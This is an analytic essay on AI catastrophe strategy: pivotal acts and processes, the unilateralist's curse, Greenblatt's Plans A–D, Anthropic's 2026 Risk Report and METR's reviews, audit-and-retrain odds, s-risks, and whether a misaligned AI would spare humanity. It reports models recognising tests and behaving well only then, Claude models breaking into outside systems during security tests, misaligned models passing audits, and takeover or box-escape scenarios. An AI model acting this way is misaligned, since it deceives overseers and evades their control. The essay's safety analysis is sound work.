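### Pivotal processes

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposes replacing pivotal acts with "pivotal processes", which would make the same sort of difference to humanity's future but would be carried out in parts by many companies and countries. His example is an "immune system" for AI, in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states agreed to it and installed the devices on their own territory. Critch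 thinks a pivotal process is safer because it happens piece by piece and frightens fewer people, though he doesn't promise that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be open about how frightening any adequate plan would be. He couldn't tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening without a proper description of it.

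Another reader pointed out technical problems with the immune system. Detectors that are too sensitive will shut down harmless computers, and ones that aren't sensitive enough will miss a rogue AI. The detectors will also fall behind the AIs they are meant to catch unless someone updates them, and a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates. This doesn't refute Critch's general point, since he asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that his example would work, but it does suggest that a good process is hard to find.

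MIRI's Rob Bensinger worried more about time. He expected careful companies to work more slowly than careless ones, and he thought someone would destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI unless something stopped them. The delay from each extra committee could therefore be fatal. He compared this to the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American regulators held back tests for the virus. That prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

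Bensinger also rejected a critic's suggestion that pivotal acts appeal to people who expect doom because such people want more variance, like a losing football team. He said he thought of a pivotal act as a specific key for a specific lock, and if no other key opens the lock, it makes no difference how risky the key looks. This is a fair reply, but it only works for someone who has good evidence about what it would take to end the danger.

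The critic gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave the critic's approach, a pivotal process, the same chance. Bensinger proposed that they keep both options open for discussion, because even someone who thinks a pivotal act probably won't be necessary should want people to have thought about it carefully in case it is.

Much of the disagreement is about whether institutions will act. One reader told Critch that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that people who expect to persuade the United Nations generally don't favour pivotal acts. The case for acting alone therefore weakens when agreement becomes more likely, as it did in 2026.

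### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone has a statistical problem even if everyone involved has good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning groups that could each take an action affecting everybody. Each group has to estimate whether the action would do good, and its estimate may be wrong. If any group can act without the others' consent, the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

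If the action is harmful, and each of N groups has an independent probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With three groups it is 14%. The chance of disaster can therefore be high even if each group is quite careful, and it rises as more groups gain the ability to act.

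The same thing happens at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have brought them there, but only one had to think it was a good idea. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

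The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If 20 groups all trust the same bad argument, they behave more like one group, and the chance of disaster falls towards 5%. The curse also supports the case for a pivotal act, because it applies to building superintelligence too. If 20 companies could build it, the least worried of them will decide whether anybody does, and someone will probably make a mistake unless something stops them.

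Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which tells people to become less willing to act alone until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to follow it:

- The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, in the hope of reaching agreement.
- Each group can correct its own estimate by supposing that it is the most optimistic. In one version of their model, a lone group should act whenever it thinks the benefit is above zero, but each of four groups should wait until its estimate is a full standard deviation above zero.
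- The groups can go on disagreeing but let a law, a vote or a chosen person decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut the risk in the example from 64% to 5%.

A majority vote would do much better than letting the tallest person decide. If the groups' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 make the same mistake is less than one in a billion. But requiring everyone to agree would be a bad rule, because it creates the opposite curse. If each group has a 5% chance of mistaking a good action for a harmful one, the chance that at least one of them will block it is 64%. A treaty that lets the United States or China veto any inspection has this weakness.

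History seems to count against the principle, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances began with people who ignored everyone else's disapproval, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger reply applies to pivotal acts. Nobody would be alive to remember a mistake that killed everyone, so a record of successful rebels can't show that such risks are acceptable.

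### When waiting could be fatal

Bostrom and colleagues' remedy looks less attractive if everyone will die before the groups finish talking. Suppose one in ten proposed pivotal acts would save humanity and the rest would doom it. Suppose also that a group studying a proposal has an 80% chance of recognising a good one and a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful one for good. If a group thinks a proposal is good, how much should it worry that others disagree?

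| Other groups consulted, all of which think the act is harmful | Chance that the act would save humanity |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 7% |
| Three | 2% |

If humanity has a 30% chance of survival without the act, the group shouldn't go ahead against even one dissenter. If the chance is only 5%, it should go ahead against two but not against three. Even if the chance is 1%, four dissenters are enough to make waiting the better choice. So a fatal delay weakens the case for conformity, but a few independent objections can restore it. (Objections count for less if the dissenters have all read the same essay.)

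The belief that waiting is fatal is also an estimate, and different groups will get it wrong in different ways. The group that acts will tend to be the one most hopeful about its own plan and most pessimistic about the alternatives. A group that is alone in thinking there is no time left should suspect that it has misjudged the time as well as the plan.

Groups can avoid part of the dilemma by discussing it early. Governments could decide years in advance who may shut down a dangerous project and on what evidence, so that nobody has to organise a vote in an emergency. Bensinger wants open discussion, which fits with this, although he and Critch would want to discuss different plans.

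But a company can't ask its competitors for permission to disable their chips without giving them time to prevent it. Where consultation is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how a majority of those able to act would vote. They also mention an argument for extending the vote to everyone the action would affect. A company that imagined either vote honestly would almost certainly expect to lose. A secret attack on other people's property would also fail Yudkowsky's test for the use of force, which is whether people can predict it and avoid it.

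### Is a national project the same thing?

For other countries, a government project to control all AI development, such as the US National Project that MIRI's researchers reject, would be much like a company carrying out a pivotal act by force. In both cases, one group would make the decision, rely on its own AI being aligned, and impose the result on people who had no say.

A government does have some advantages. It can lawfully close or take over companies at home, it has no higher authority that could seize its computers, and in a democracy voters can remove its leaders. But these advantages mostly don't apply abroad. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national laws would only turn a problem between individuals into one between countries, in which the most optimistic country acts. Critch's worries about fear and haste are also more serious when the frightened competitors have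 nuclear weapons.

A national project would be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense only if it ended the danger. A government seeking supremacy might stop its foreign rivals and then keep building more powerful AI itself, leaving people just as likely to die from a misaligned system.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The comparison is apt. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so he told a colleague, which set off Britain's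 bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

### What its proponents say now

MIRI has stopped presenting a pivotal act as its main hope. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, it stopped focusing on technical research around 2022. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) prioritized policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) again called a halt the best of its four futures. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

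Some people think MIRI should have given up much sooner. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, who had argued about this with Yudkowsky for years, criticises MIRI's plan from around 2013 to build an AI that would itself transform the world. Dai thinks there were already good enough reasons to reject the plan, though a defender might say it was worth a try because nobody then knew how hard alignment was.

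According to one reply to Dai, a defender could argue that any other group that built such an AI would also be doing something most of the world didn't want, and would also put a few people in a position to seize enormous power. The defender could add that if a group waited for the world's consent, someone else would build the AI first. This is a good argument against trusting the other groups, but it supports building the AI yourself only if nobody can stop all of them.

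The AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the whole plan depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. Joint regulation of this kind is a pivotal process in Critch's terms.

A halt might only postpone the problem. Another reader of Dai's essay understands Yudkowsky to now believe that a ban could delay superintelligence by perhaps ten or twenty years, after which people would need a different plan. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, which was already on Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts and requires neither a powerful AI nor an attack on anyone.

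## Small risk reductions without a full solution

Pivotal acts and long halts are attempts to end the danger. Most people who work on AI safety instead try to make catastrophe a little less likely, and hope that their partial measures, with some luck, will add up to enough to prevent it.

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argues that people would have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover, though not one good enough to relax about, even if the groups that worry about misaligned AI barely grow in size or influence. He also assumes that their research produces no great surprises. He had already written two stories in which humanity avoids catastrophe, but both needed a leading AI company and an organisation that sets safety standards to make many good choices.

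Karnofsky imagines a first stage in which a company builds AI systems roughly as capable as people and takes fairly ordinary precautions, such as giving accurate feedback in training and using some AI systems to check others. Nobody knows how hard it is to make such systems safe, and Karnofsky thinks it might be extremely hard or might turn out to be easy. If it is easy enough, then in a second stage the company can run huge numbers of these systems, which could do alignment research and help defend against dangerous AI from less careful developers. Nobody would need to know how to align a superintelligence before the first stage began.

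Karnofsky recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, AI projects that are successful and careful, and information security. He thinks this is about as much of a plan as people need for now. He admits that many people who worry about AI expect the careful projects to do more harm than good.

One reader of the essay doubted that companies would take even ordinary precautions. Social media firms did little to keep their products from changing society for the worse, and the food industry did little about obesity. The reader thought people were getting better at inventing things but not at dealing with the side effects. Karnofsky's argument can still hold despite such a poor record, but only if the problem needs little care.

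### A spread of difficulties

Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measured how much care developers and governments take, and that the score today is 20. Catastrophe happens if the score is lower than the problem requires. Nobody knows what it requires, but here are two views about it, with invented numbers:

| Care the problem requires | Broad view | Steep view |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 30% | 1% |
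| 20 to 30 | 15% | 1% |
| 30 to 50 | 20% | 3% |
| 50 to 80 | 15% | 15% |
| More than 80 | 20% | 80% |

On the broad view, people have a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe with the care they take now. If every required level of care between 20 and 30 is equally likely, each extra point of care in that range adds 1.5 percentage points to that chance. A better way of monitoring AI models that raised the score from 20 to 22 would therefore raise the chance from 30% to 33%. It would prevent catastrophe if the problem requires 21 but make no difference if it requires 15 or 60, and nobody can tell beforehand which is true.

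If F(c) is the probability that a score of c is enough, raising the score from c to c + d increases that probability by F(c + d) − F(c). All the benefit comes from cases where a score of c is too low but c + d is enough.

On the steep view, the same monitoring system adds only 0.2 percentage points. For someone certain that the problem requires a score above 80, it adds nothing, and neither would ten such systems, because they would only bring the score to 40. For that person, Karnofsky's argument fails completely, and the only measures worth trying are ones that could take the score past 80.

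Few people can justify that much certainty. Someone who puts 90% on the problem being out of reach and 10% on the broad view should still expect the monitoring system to add 0.3 percentage points. That is a tenth of the gain expected on the broad view, but still a good result for one piece of engineering.

Small measures that achieve nothing separately can also be valuable together. If preventing a catastrophe requires a score of 40 and existing efforts score 20, a safety technique worth ten points isn't enough, and neither is a law worth ten points. Both together would prevent the catastrophe, but someone who judged them one at a time would reject both.

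A single score doesn't show that different measures protect against different things. Excellent security against thieves, for example, does not make the company's own copy of a model behave safely. The required score also rises as AI becomes more capable, so precautions that are enough for one generation of models may be too weak for the next. Suppose each generation carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Over ten generations, the total risk is about 40%. Measures that halve the risk from each generation reduce the total to about 22%, which is a large gain but still leaves a risk that needs to be reduced further. Karnofsky's story works only if partial measures hold until AI systems help people find something better.

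### How much delay will people accept?

The best partial measures depend on how much time and money people will spend on them. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, sorts the possibilities by political will, from strong international cooperation down to a company where only a few people take the danger seriously. The first two columns below are his, and the other three continue the invented example.

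| Plan | Time for safety work | Care | Chance of avoiding catastrophe (broad view) | Chance (steep view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: countries cooperate closely | About 10 years | 80 | 80% | 20% |
| B: the US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 50 | 65% | 5% |
| C: the leading company uses up its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 30 | 45% | 2% |
| D: a small team works inside a company that gives it little support | Little or none | 20 | 30% | 1% |

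He also has a Plan E, for even less will than Plan D.

With ten years, people could invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly, but the leading company can't do that in a few months. Greenblatt expects it to try to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky". Under Plan D, the team has limited computing power and can't make the company wait, so it needs measures that are ready to use and need little computing power. A five-year research programme could be very valuable under Plan A but almost useless under Plan D.

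People can also try to move the world from one plan to another. In the invented example, a campaign that shifts one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the broad view. Shifting the same amount from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.5 points, just over three times as much. On the steep view, the shift to Plan A is worth 19 times the shift to Plan C. A pessimist should therefore prefer to campaign for international cooperation unless it is much harder to get than a careful company.

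The real world seems closer to Plan D than to Plan C. Company leaders now call for a slowdown, but Plan C requires a company to use up its lead even if nobody else slows down. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable.

### How good are the present measures?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers from the company's own models. It argues that the models probably don't have strong abilities that they could hide, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. It also argues that if such misalignment does exist, the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

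METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic showed them but left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

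So July's models seem to have been safe because they were too limited to need much care, and the review is poor evidence that developers took much. This matters because the models' limitations will be the first part of the safety argument to stop holding. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. Improvements in alignment and safeguards would together have to cut the risk by a factor of 25 to bring it back to 0.1%.

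The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For a second review, on the danger that AI will automate AI research, Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with this data, METR was still very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, as were Anthropic's own researchers.

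A model may also recognise that its behaviour is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment and doubted that alignment tests were reliable when models knew they were being tested. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its August assessment, along with the possibility that models' abilities or behaviour will change suddenly as they get larger.

Companies can also overlook misbehaviour that has already happened. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff found a fourth, from January, only in August, when they were collecting transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found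 nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring, and so is the discovery of the fourth incident through an outside evaluator's request. But the company took about seven months to notice a break-in by its own model, and a more capable model could do a great deal in that time.

### Checking and trying again

If no single check is reliable, a company can use several and repeat them. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how researchers could audit a model in many ways at once during training. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training, and try again until they have a system that seems well aligned. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the problem is so hard.

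This procedure works much better if alignment is fairly easy. Suppose half of all attempts produce an aligned model, and the audits catch four out of five misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If the company tries again until a model passes, the chance that it ends up with a misaligned model falls from 50% to 17%. But if only one attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, that chance falls only from 95% to 79%, because a misaligned model will probably pass the audits before the company produces an aligned one.

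The quality of the audits also matters. If models recognise audits and behave well during them, so that the audits catch only one misaligned model in five, the chance of ending up with a misaligned model is 44% even when half of all attempts to train an aligned model succeed.

Both numbers are unknown for real models. Outside evaluators could estimate the second by arranging misbehaviour and measuring how often the company catches it, though this may not work for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. The first is harder, because estimating it requires knowing which models are really aligned.

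### Coxon's resignation

Many partial measures need people inside AI companies to carry them out. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon decided he could no longer work for an AI company and announced that he was leaving the industry. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, not that it was fake. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves whether to develop something so dangerous.

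He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares. Giving up those shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

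Coxon's main charge is therefore a prediction about incentives rather than a report of wrongdoing. Outsiders could check it by following what companies do as competition increases. If companies shorten their safety tests, launch models over their staff's objections or weaken their commitments, that would support his prediction. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is some evidence for his view, though the company defends the change as a way to stay flexible.

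### Influence from the inside

Dario Amodei thinks a careful company at the frontier of AI development can improve the whole industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, so that other companies have to match it. He calls this a "race to the top" and says he has learned repeatedly that it works far better when that company is at the frontier.

In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record against the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin by listing things the company had done for safety at a cost to its business. It had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had also delayed the release of its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's objections included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden important parts of state law. Amodei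 replied that the first two were ordinary business and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that Anthropic lost a lot by making the sacrifices but suspects that it had little choice about several of them. Neither list shows what the company would have done without its safety staff, so neither can settle how much influence they have. Records of internal decisions would be better evidence, because they could show what the company planned before its safety staff objected, what it did afterwards, and what it gave up by changing its plans. To test the race to the top, researchers would also have to find out whether rivals adopted the same precaution and, if so, whether they did it because of Anthropic, a law or an accident.

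### Would someone worse take the job?

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because if their companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton argues that there are other choices, because people can decide to build the technology differently.

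The value of an employee staying is the difference between how much their work reduces risk and how much their replacement's would. Suppose a safety researcher averts 12 microdooms, and the person who would take over the job would avert nine. Staying then averts three microdooms. If the company would leave the post empty, staying averts all 12.

The argument is weaker for someone in Coxon's position, whose job was to help make models more capable. If an equally good researcher replaces him, his departure hardly changes how fast the company moves, and the company loses nothing that would make it safer. If good researchers are scarce, his departure slows the company a little. The prospect of being replaced is a reason for him to stay only if his successor would be less careful or less willing to speak up.

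Companies' staffing records could provide some evidence of what happens after a safety researcher leaves, including whether the company fills the post, whether the team keeps its share of computing power, and whether the newcomers object to risky decisions as often. The effects might be quite different if many people left together, because a company can replace one researcher within months but couldn't easily replace several hundred.

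### Do safety staff make the race look responsible?

Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", and accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic has presented itself as more responsible than the other leading AI companies since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. Both companies are preparing to go public, which may make a reputation for safety more valuable.

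Coxon's accusation against the companies also raises a problem for their safety staff. If Anthropic is reckless, a respected safety team may help it look responsible to recruits, investors and politicians. That might do more harm than the team's research prevents.

Employees who stay at a company don't have to protect its reputation, though, and those who publicly voice concerns protect it much less than those who keep quiet. Two current Anthropic employees, one of them Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, Huamani reports. The warning probably carried more weight because people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed it.

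To find out how much cover a safety team provides, researchers could ask new employees whether they would have joined the company if it had no safety team. They could also study how companies use their safety work when they lobby. If a company cites its safety team to argue against binding rules, and legislators repeat the argument, the team is providing cover. If the team's staff mostly help legislators write stronger rules, the worry about cover is probably misplaced. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its draft bill are evidence for opposite conclusions.

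How much this matters depends on the difficulty of the problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is far beyond those methods. To illustrate with the invented scores, suppose a safety team adds two points of care under Plan D, but its reassuring presence shifts two percentage points of probability from Plan A to Plan D. On the broad view, the team's work adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the lost cooperation subtracts about 1, so the team does good overall. On the steep view, the work adds 0.2 points and the lost cooperation subtracts almost 0.4, so the team does harm overall.

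Benton chose to join METR, an outside evaluator that can look for the same dangers without making an AI company look better than it is. He wants companies to report safety incidents and near misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and submit to independent assessments. He doubts that politicians will be willing to slow AI down while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. But METR still depends on the companies for access.

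## Limiting the damage if alignment fails

Audits, outside evaluators and careful companies can all make a catastrophe less likely. People can also try to limit the damage if one happens, and a pessimist about alignment has more reason to do this than an optimist.

Let p be the chance of success, S the value of success, and F the average value of what happens otherwise. The expected value of the future is

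pS + (1 − p)F.

Raising p by one percentage point adds (S − F)/100, and raising F by one unit adds 1 − p. Suppose that success is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and failure always means extinction. At a 5% chance of success, one more percentage point is worth the same as raising F by about 1.05, because 0.95 × 1.05 is about 1. An optimist would need a much larger improvement in F to match the same point:

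| Chance of success | Rise in F worth as much as one more percentage point |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |

The formula doesn't show which of the two is easier to change. F also covers futures in which nobody solves alignment and nobody builds superintelligence, so a halt raises F by making those futures more likely. Damage limitation is for the futures in which someone builds a misaligned superintelligence anyway.

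### Failures worse than extinction

A misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, or it might take control and leave some people alive with no say in the future. It might also cause suffering on such a scale that the outcome would be far worse than extinction, which researchers call a suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

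An AI could cause suffering without being cruel. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, imagines a superintelligence that runs vast numbers of worker programs to design technology and manage its expansion into space. If some of those programs could suffer, and suffering made them slightly more useful, an indifferent AI would have no reason to prevent it. The AI might also simulate the evolution of life on whole planets to learn what aliens are likely to want, or go to war with another superintelligence. Great intelligence doesn't rule out war because, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, the best strategy under uncertainty can still end in a conflict that leaves everyone worse off.

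People could also cause such a future by using an AI they control to punish their enemies, or by nearly succeeding at alignment. In Gloor's example of the latter, an AI's makers try to describe human-like beings and good conditions for them but make a mistake, and the AI fills the universe with miserable creatures.

Even a small chance of such an outcome can dominate F. Suppose a failure has a 60% chance of causing extinction, a 39% chance of leaving survivors in a future worth 10, and a 1% chance of causing suffering worth −1,000. F is then −6.1. Replacing half of that 1% with extinction would raise F by 5, which at a 5% chance of success is worth as much as 4.5 more percentage points of success. (A bad enough F also undermines the case for risky bets.)

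Progress on alignment could do harm if it makes near misses more likely. Suppose success is worth 100, a near miss is worth −300, and every other outcome is worth 0. If a research programme raises the chance of success from 5% to 7% but also raises the chance of a near miss from 1% to 2%, the expected value falls from 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real alignment research has this effect, but the possibility is a reason to care about which problems researchers solve first.

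### Fail-safe measures

Gloor calls measures that limit the harm from a failure "fail-safe". He thinks it may be much easier to avoid the worst futures than to hit one very good one. Few people were working on this when he wrote, and he expected people with very different values to support it, since almost nobody wants vast suffering. He suggests several approaches:

- Developers could give an AI a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main one, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks.
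- Researchers could test early systems on "dummy goals" that are easy to program and hard enough to measure progress, but would lead to a tolerable result if a system unexpectedly became superintelligent.
- Safety researchers could concentrate on the kind of AI whose failures would be worst.
- Alignment researchers could start with the problems that, left unsolved, would turn a near success into a disaster.

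The usual objection is that such work is too speculative to direct well. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which builds on Gloor's proposals, describes the work as mostly theoretical so far. If an AI's main goal fails because nobody can control which goals a network learns, a backup goal will probably fail for the same reason. Gloor expected it to be hard to agree on the safety checks and to persuade careless developers to adopt any of these measures. He also warned that the research must not speed up AI development.

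It can even be hard to tell whether a change would help. Gloor distinguishes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible from one that only wants to protect a single paperclip. For the first, every computer uses material that could have become paperclips. The second could achieve its goal easily and have enormous resources left over for simulations and worker programs, so he tentatively considers it more dangerous. But an AI that is easy to satisfy is also easier to bargain with, and may have less reason to take everything people need. Someone who fears extinction might therefore prefer the second kind.

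This uncertainty is a good reason to study fail-safe measures before adopting most of them. Dummy goals are an exception, because choosing harmless tasks for early tests takes little effort and is unlikely to make anything worse.

### Would a misaligned AI spare people?

For people alive today, F depends mostly on whether an AI that had taken over would kill them. Sparing them would require very little of the AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky notes that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth.

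Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence that captures the Sun's energy to leave Earth its sunlight, even though Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. The small size of the share would matter only if the AI had some reason to leave it. Nor could people count on buying the sunlight. Their work might be worth less to the AI than the energy, just as many horses were no longer worth the cost of their hay once cars replaced them. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the stronger country might still gain more by taking the other's land.

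Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would still kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and Earth would freeze if it took all the sunlight. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that competed with it.

Christiano replied that these motives are very weak. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, on strangers and on gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain, even a faint preference about what happens to people would determine whether the AI killed them, and Christiano doesn't see how anyone can be confident that an AI would have no such preference. He still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions. Rival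 AIs at war might be unable to risk any delay, and a fairly weak AI might have to kill people to win.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans. But he expected it to build its own improved version of them, much as people who preserve a wilderness might redesign it to suit their tastes. He said he wasn't confident that people would get nothing, and that his essay was only about a completely indifferent AI.

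In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or was racing other AIs. Together, these estimates imply about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

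A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something is different from being willing to give up a little for it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches. Likewise, an AI that liked having people around, but liked an extra galaxy more, would take the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up a little for people, just as most people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. Another reader saw only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. If that is right, the 70% falls to about 10%.

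No experiment on today's models can settle this, and near-certainty in either direction seems unjustified. How much it matters also depends on a person's values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might assign a value of 40 out of 100 to a future in which half of them survive. Each extra percentage point in the chance of success would then be worth 0.6 instead of 1. Soares cares mainly about what people could do with the rest of the universe, so for him a spared Earth hardly changes F.

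### Why decision theory doesn't guarantee mercy

Some people hope that a superintelligence would cooperate with humanity because cooperating would be rational under the best theory of rational choice. This hope comes from the twin prisoner's dilemma, the problem used in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, in which two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

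When two identical copies of an agent face a prisoner's dilemma, causal decision theory recommends defecting, because it considers only what an action causes, and defecting is better for each copy whatever the other does. But identical copies will make the same choice, so they do better if their shared way of deciding leads them to cooperate. Logical decision theories recommend cooperating for that reason.

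Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, thinks people have mistaken this for friendliness. An agent that follows such a theory cooperates with its copy because it gains by doing so. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does the same thing regardless. Soares then considers people who have a paperclip-making AI locked in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe:

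1. The AI will hand over half the universe only if that gets it more paperclips.
2. By the time it has to pay, people have already released it. Paying can have helped it only if they released it because they correctly foresaw that it would pay.
3. Suppose they couldn't tell, but guessed that there was a 50% chance, and decided that an expected quarter of the universe was good enough. They would also have released an AI that planned to cheat, so the AI loses nothing by cheating.
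4. To do better, they would have to understand its mind well enough to predict its distant decisions, and to specify exactly what they wanted in return. People who could do that could probably build an aligned AI instead.

He adds that a real superintelligence would manipulate its way out of the box long before anyone reached the fourth step.

People could promise that if the AI gave them half of the universe, they would use it to simulate the AI many times and reward the copies that did the same. The AI might then suspect that it was a copy. Soares replies that the reward could come only from what the AI had given them. In his example, the AI gets a whole universe of paperclips if it refuses and 0.51 of a universe if it accepts. Threatening to punish the copies wouldn't work either, because giving in to threats invites more of them.

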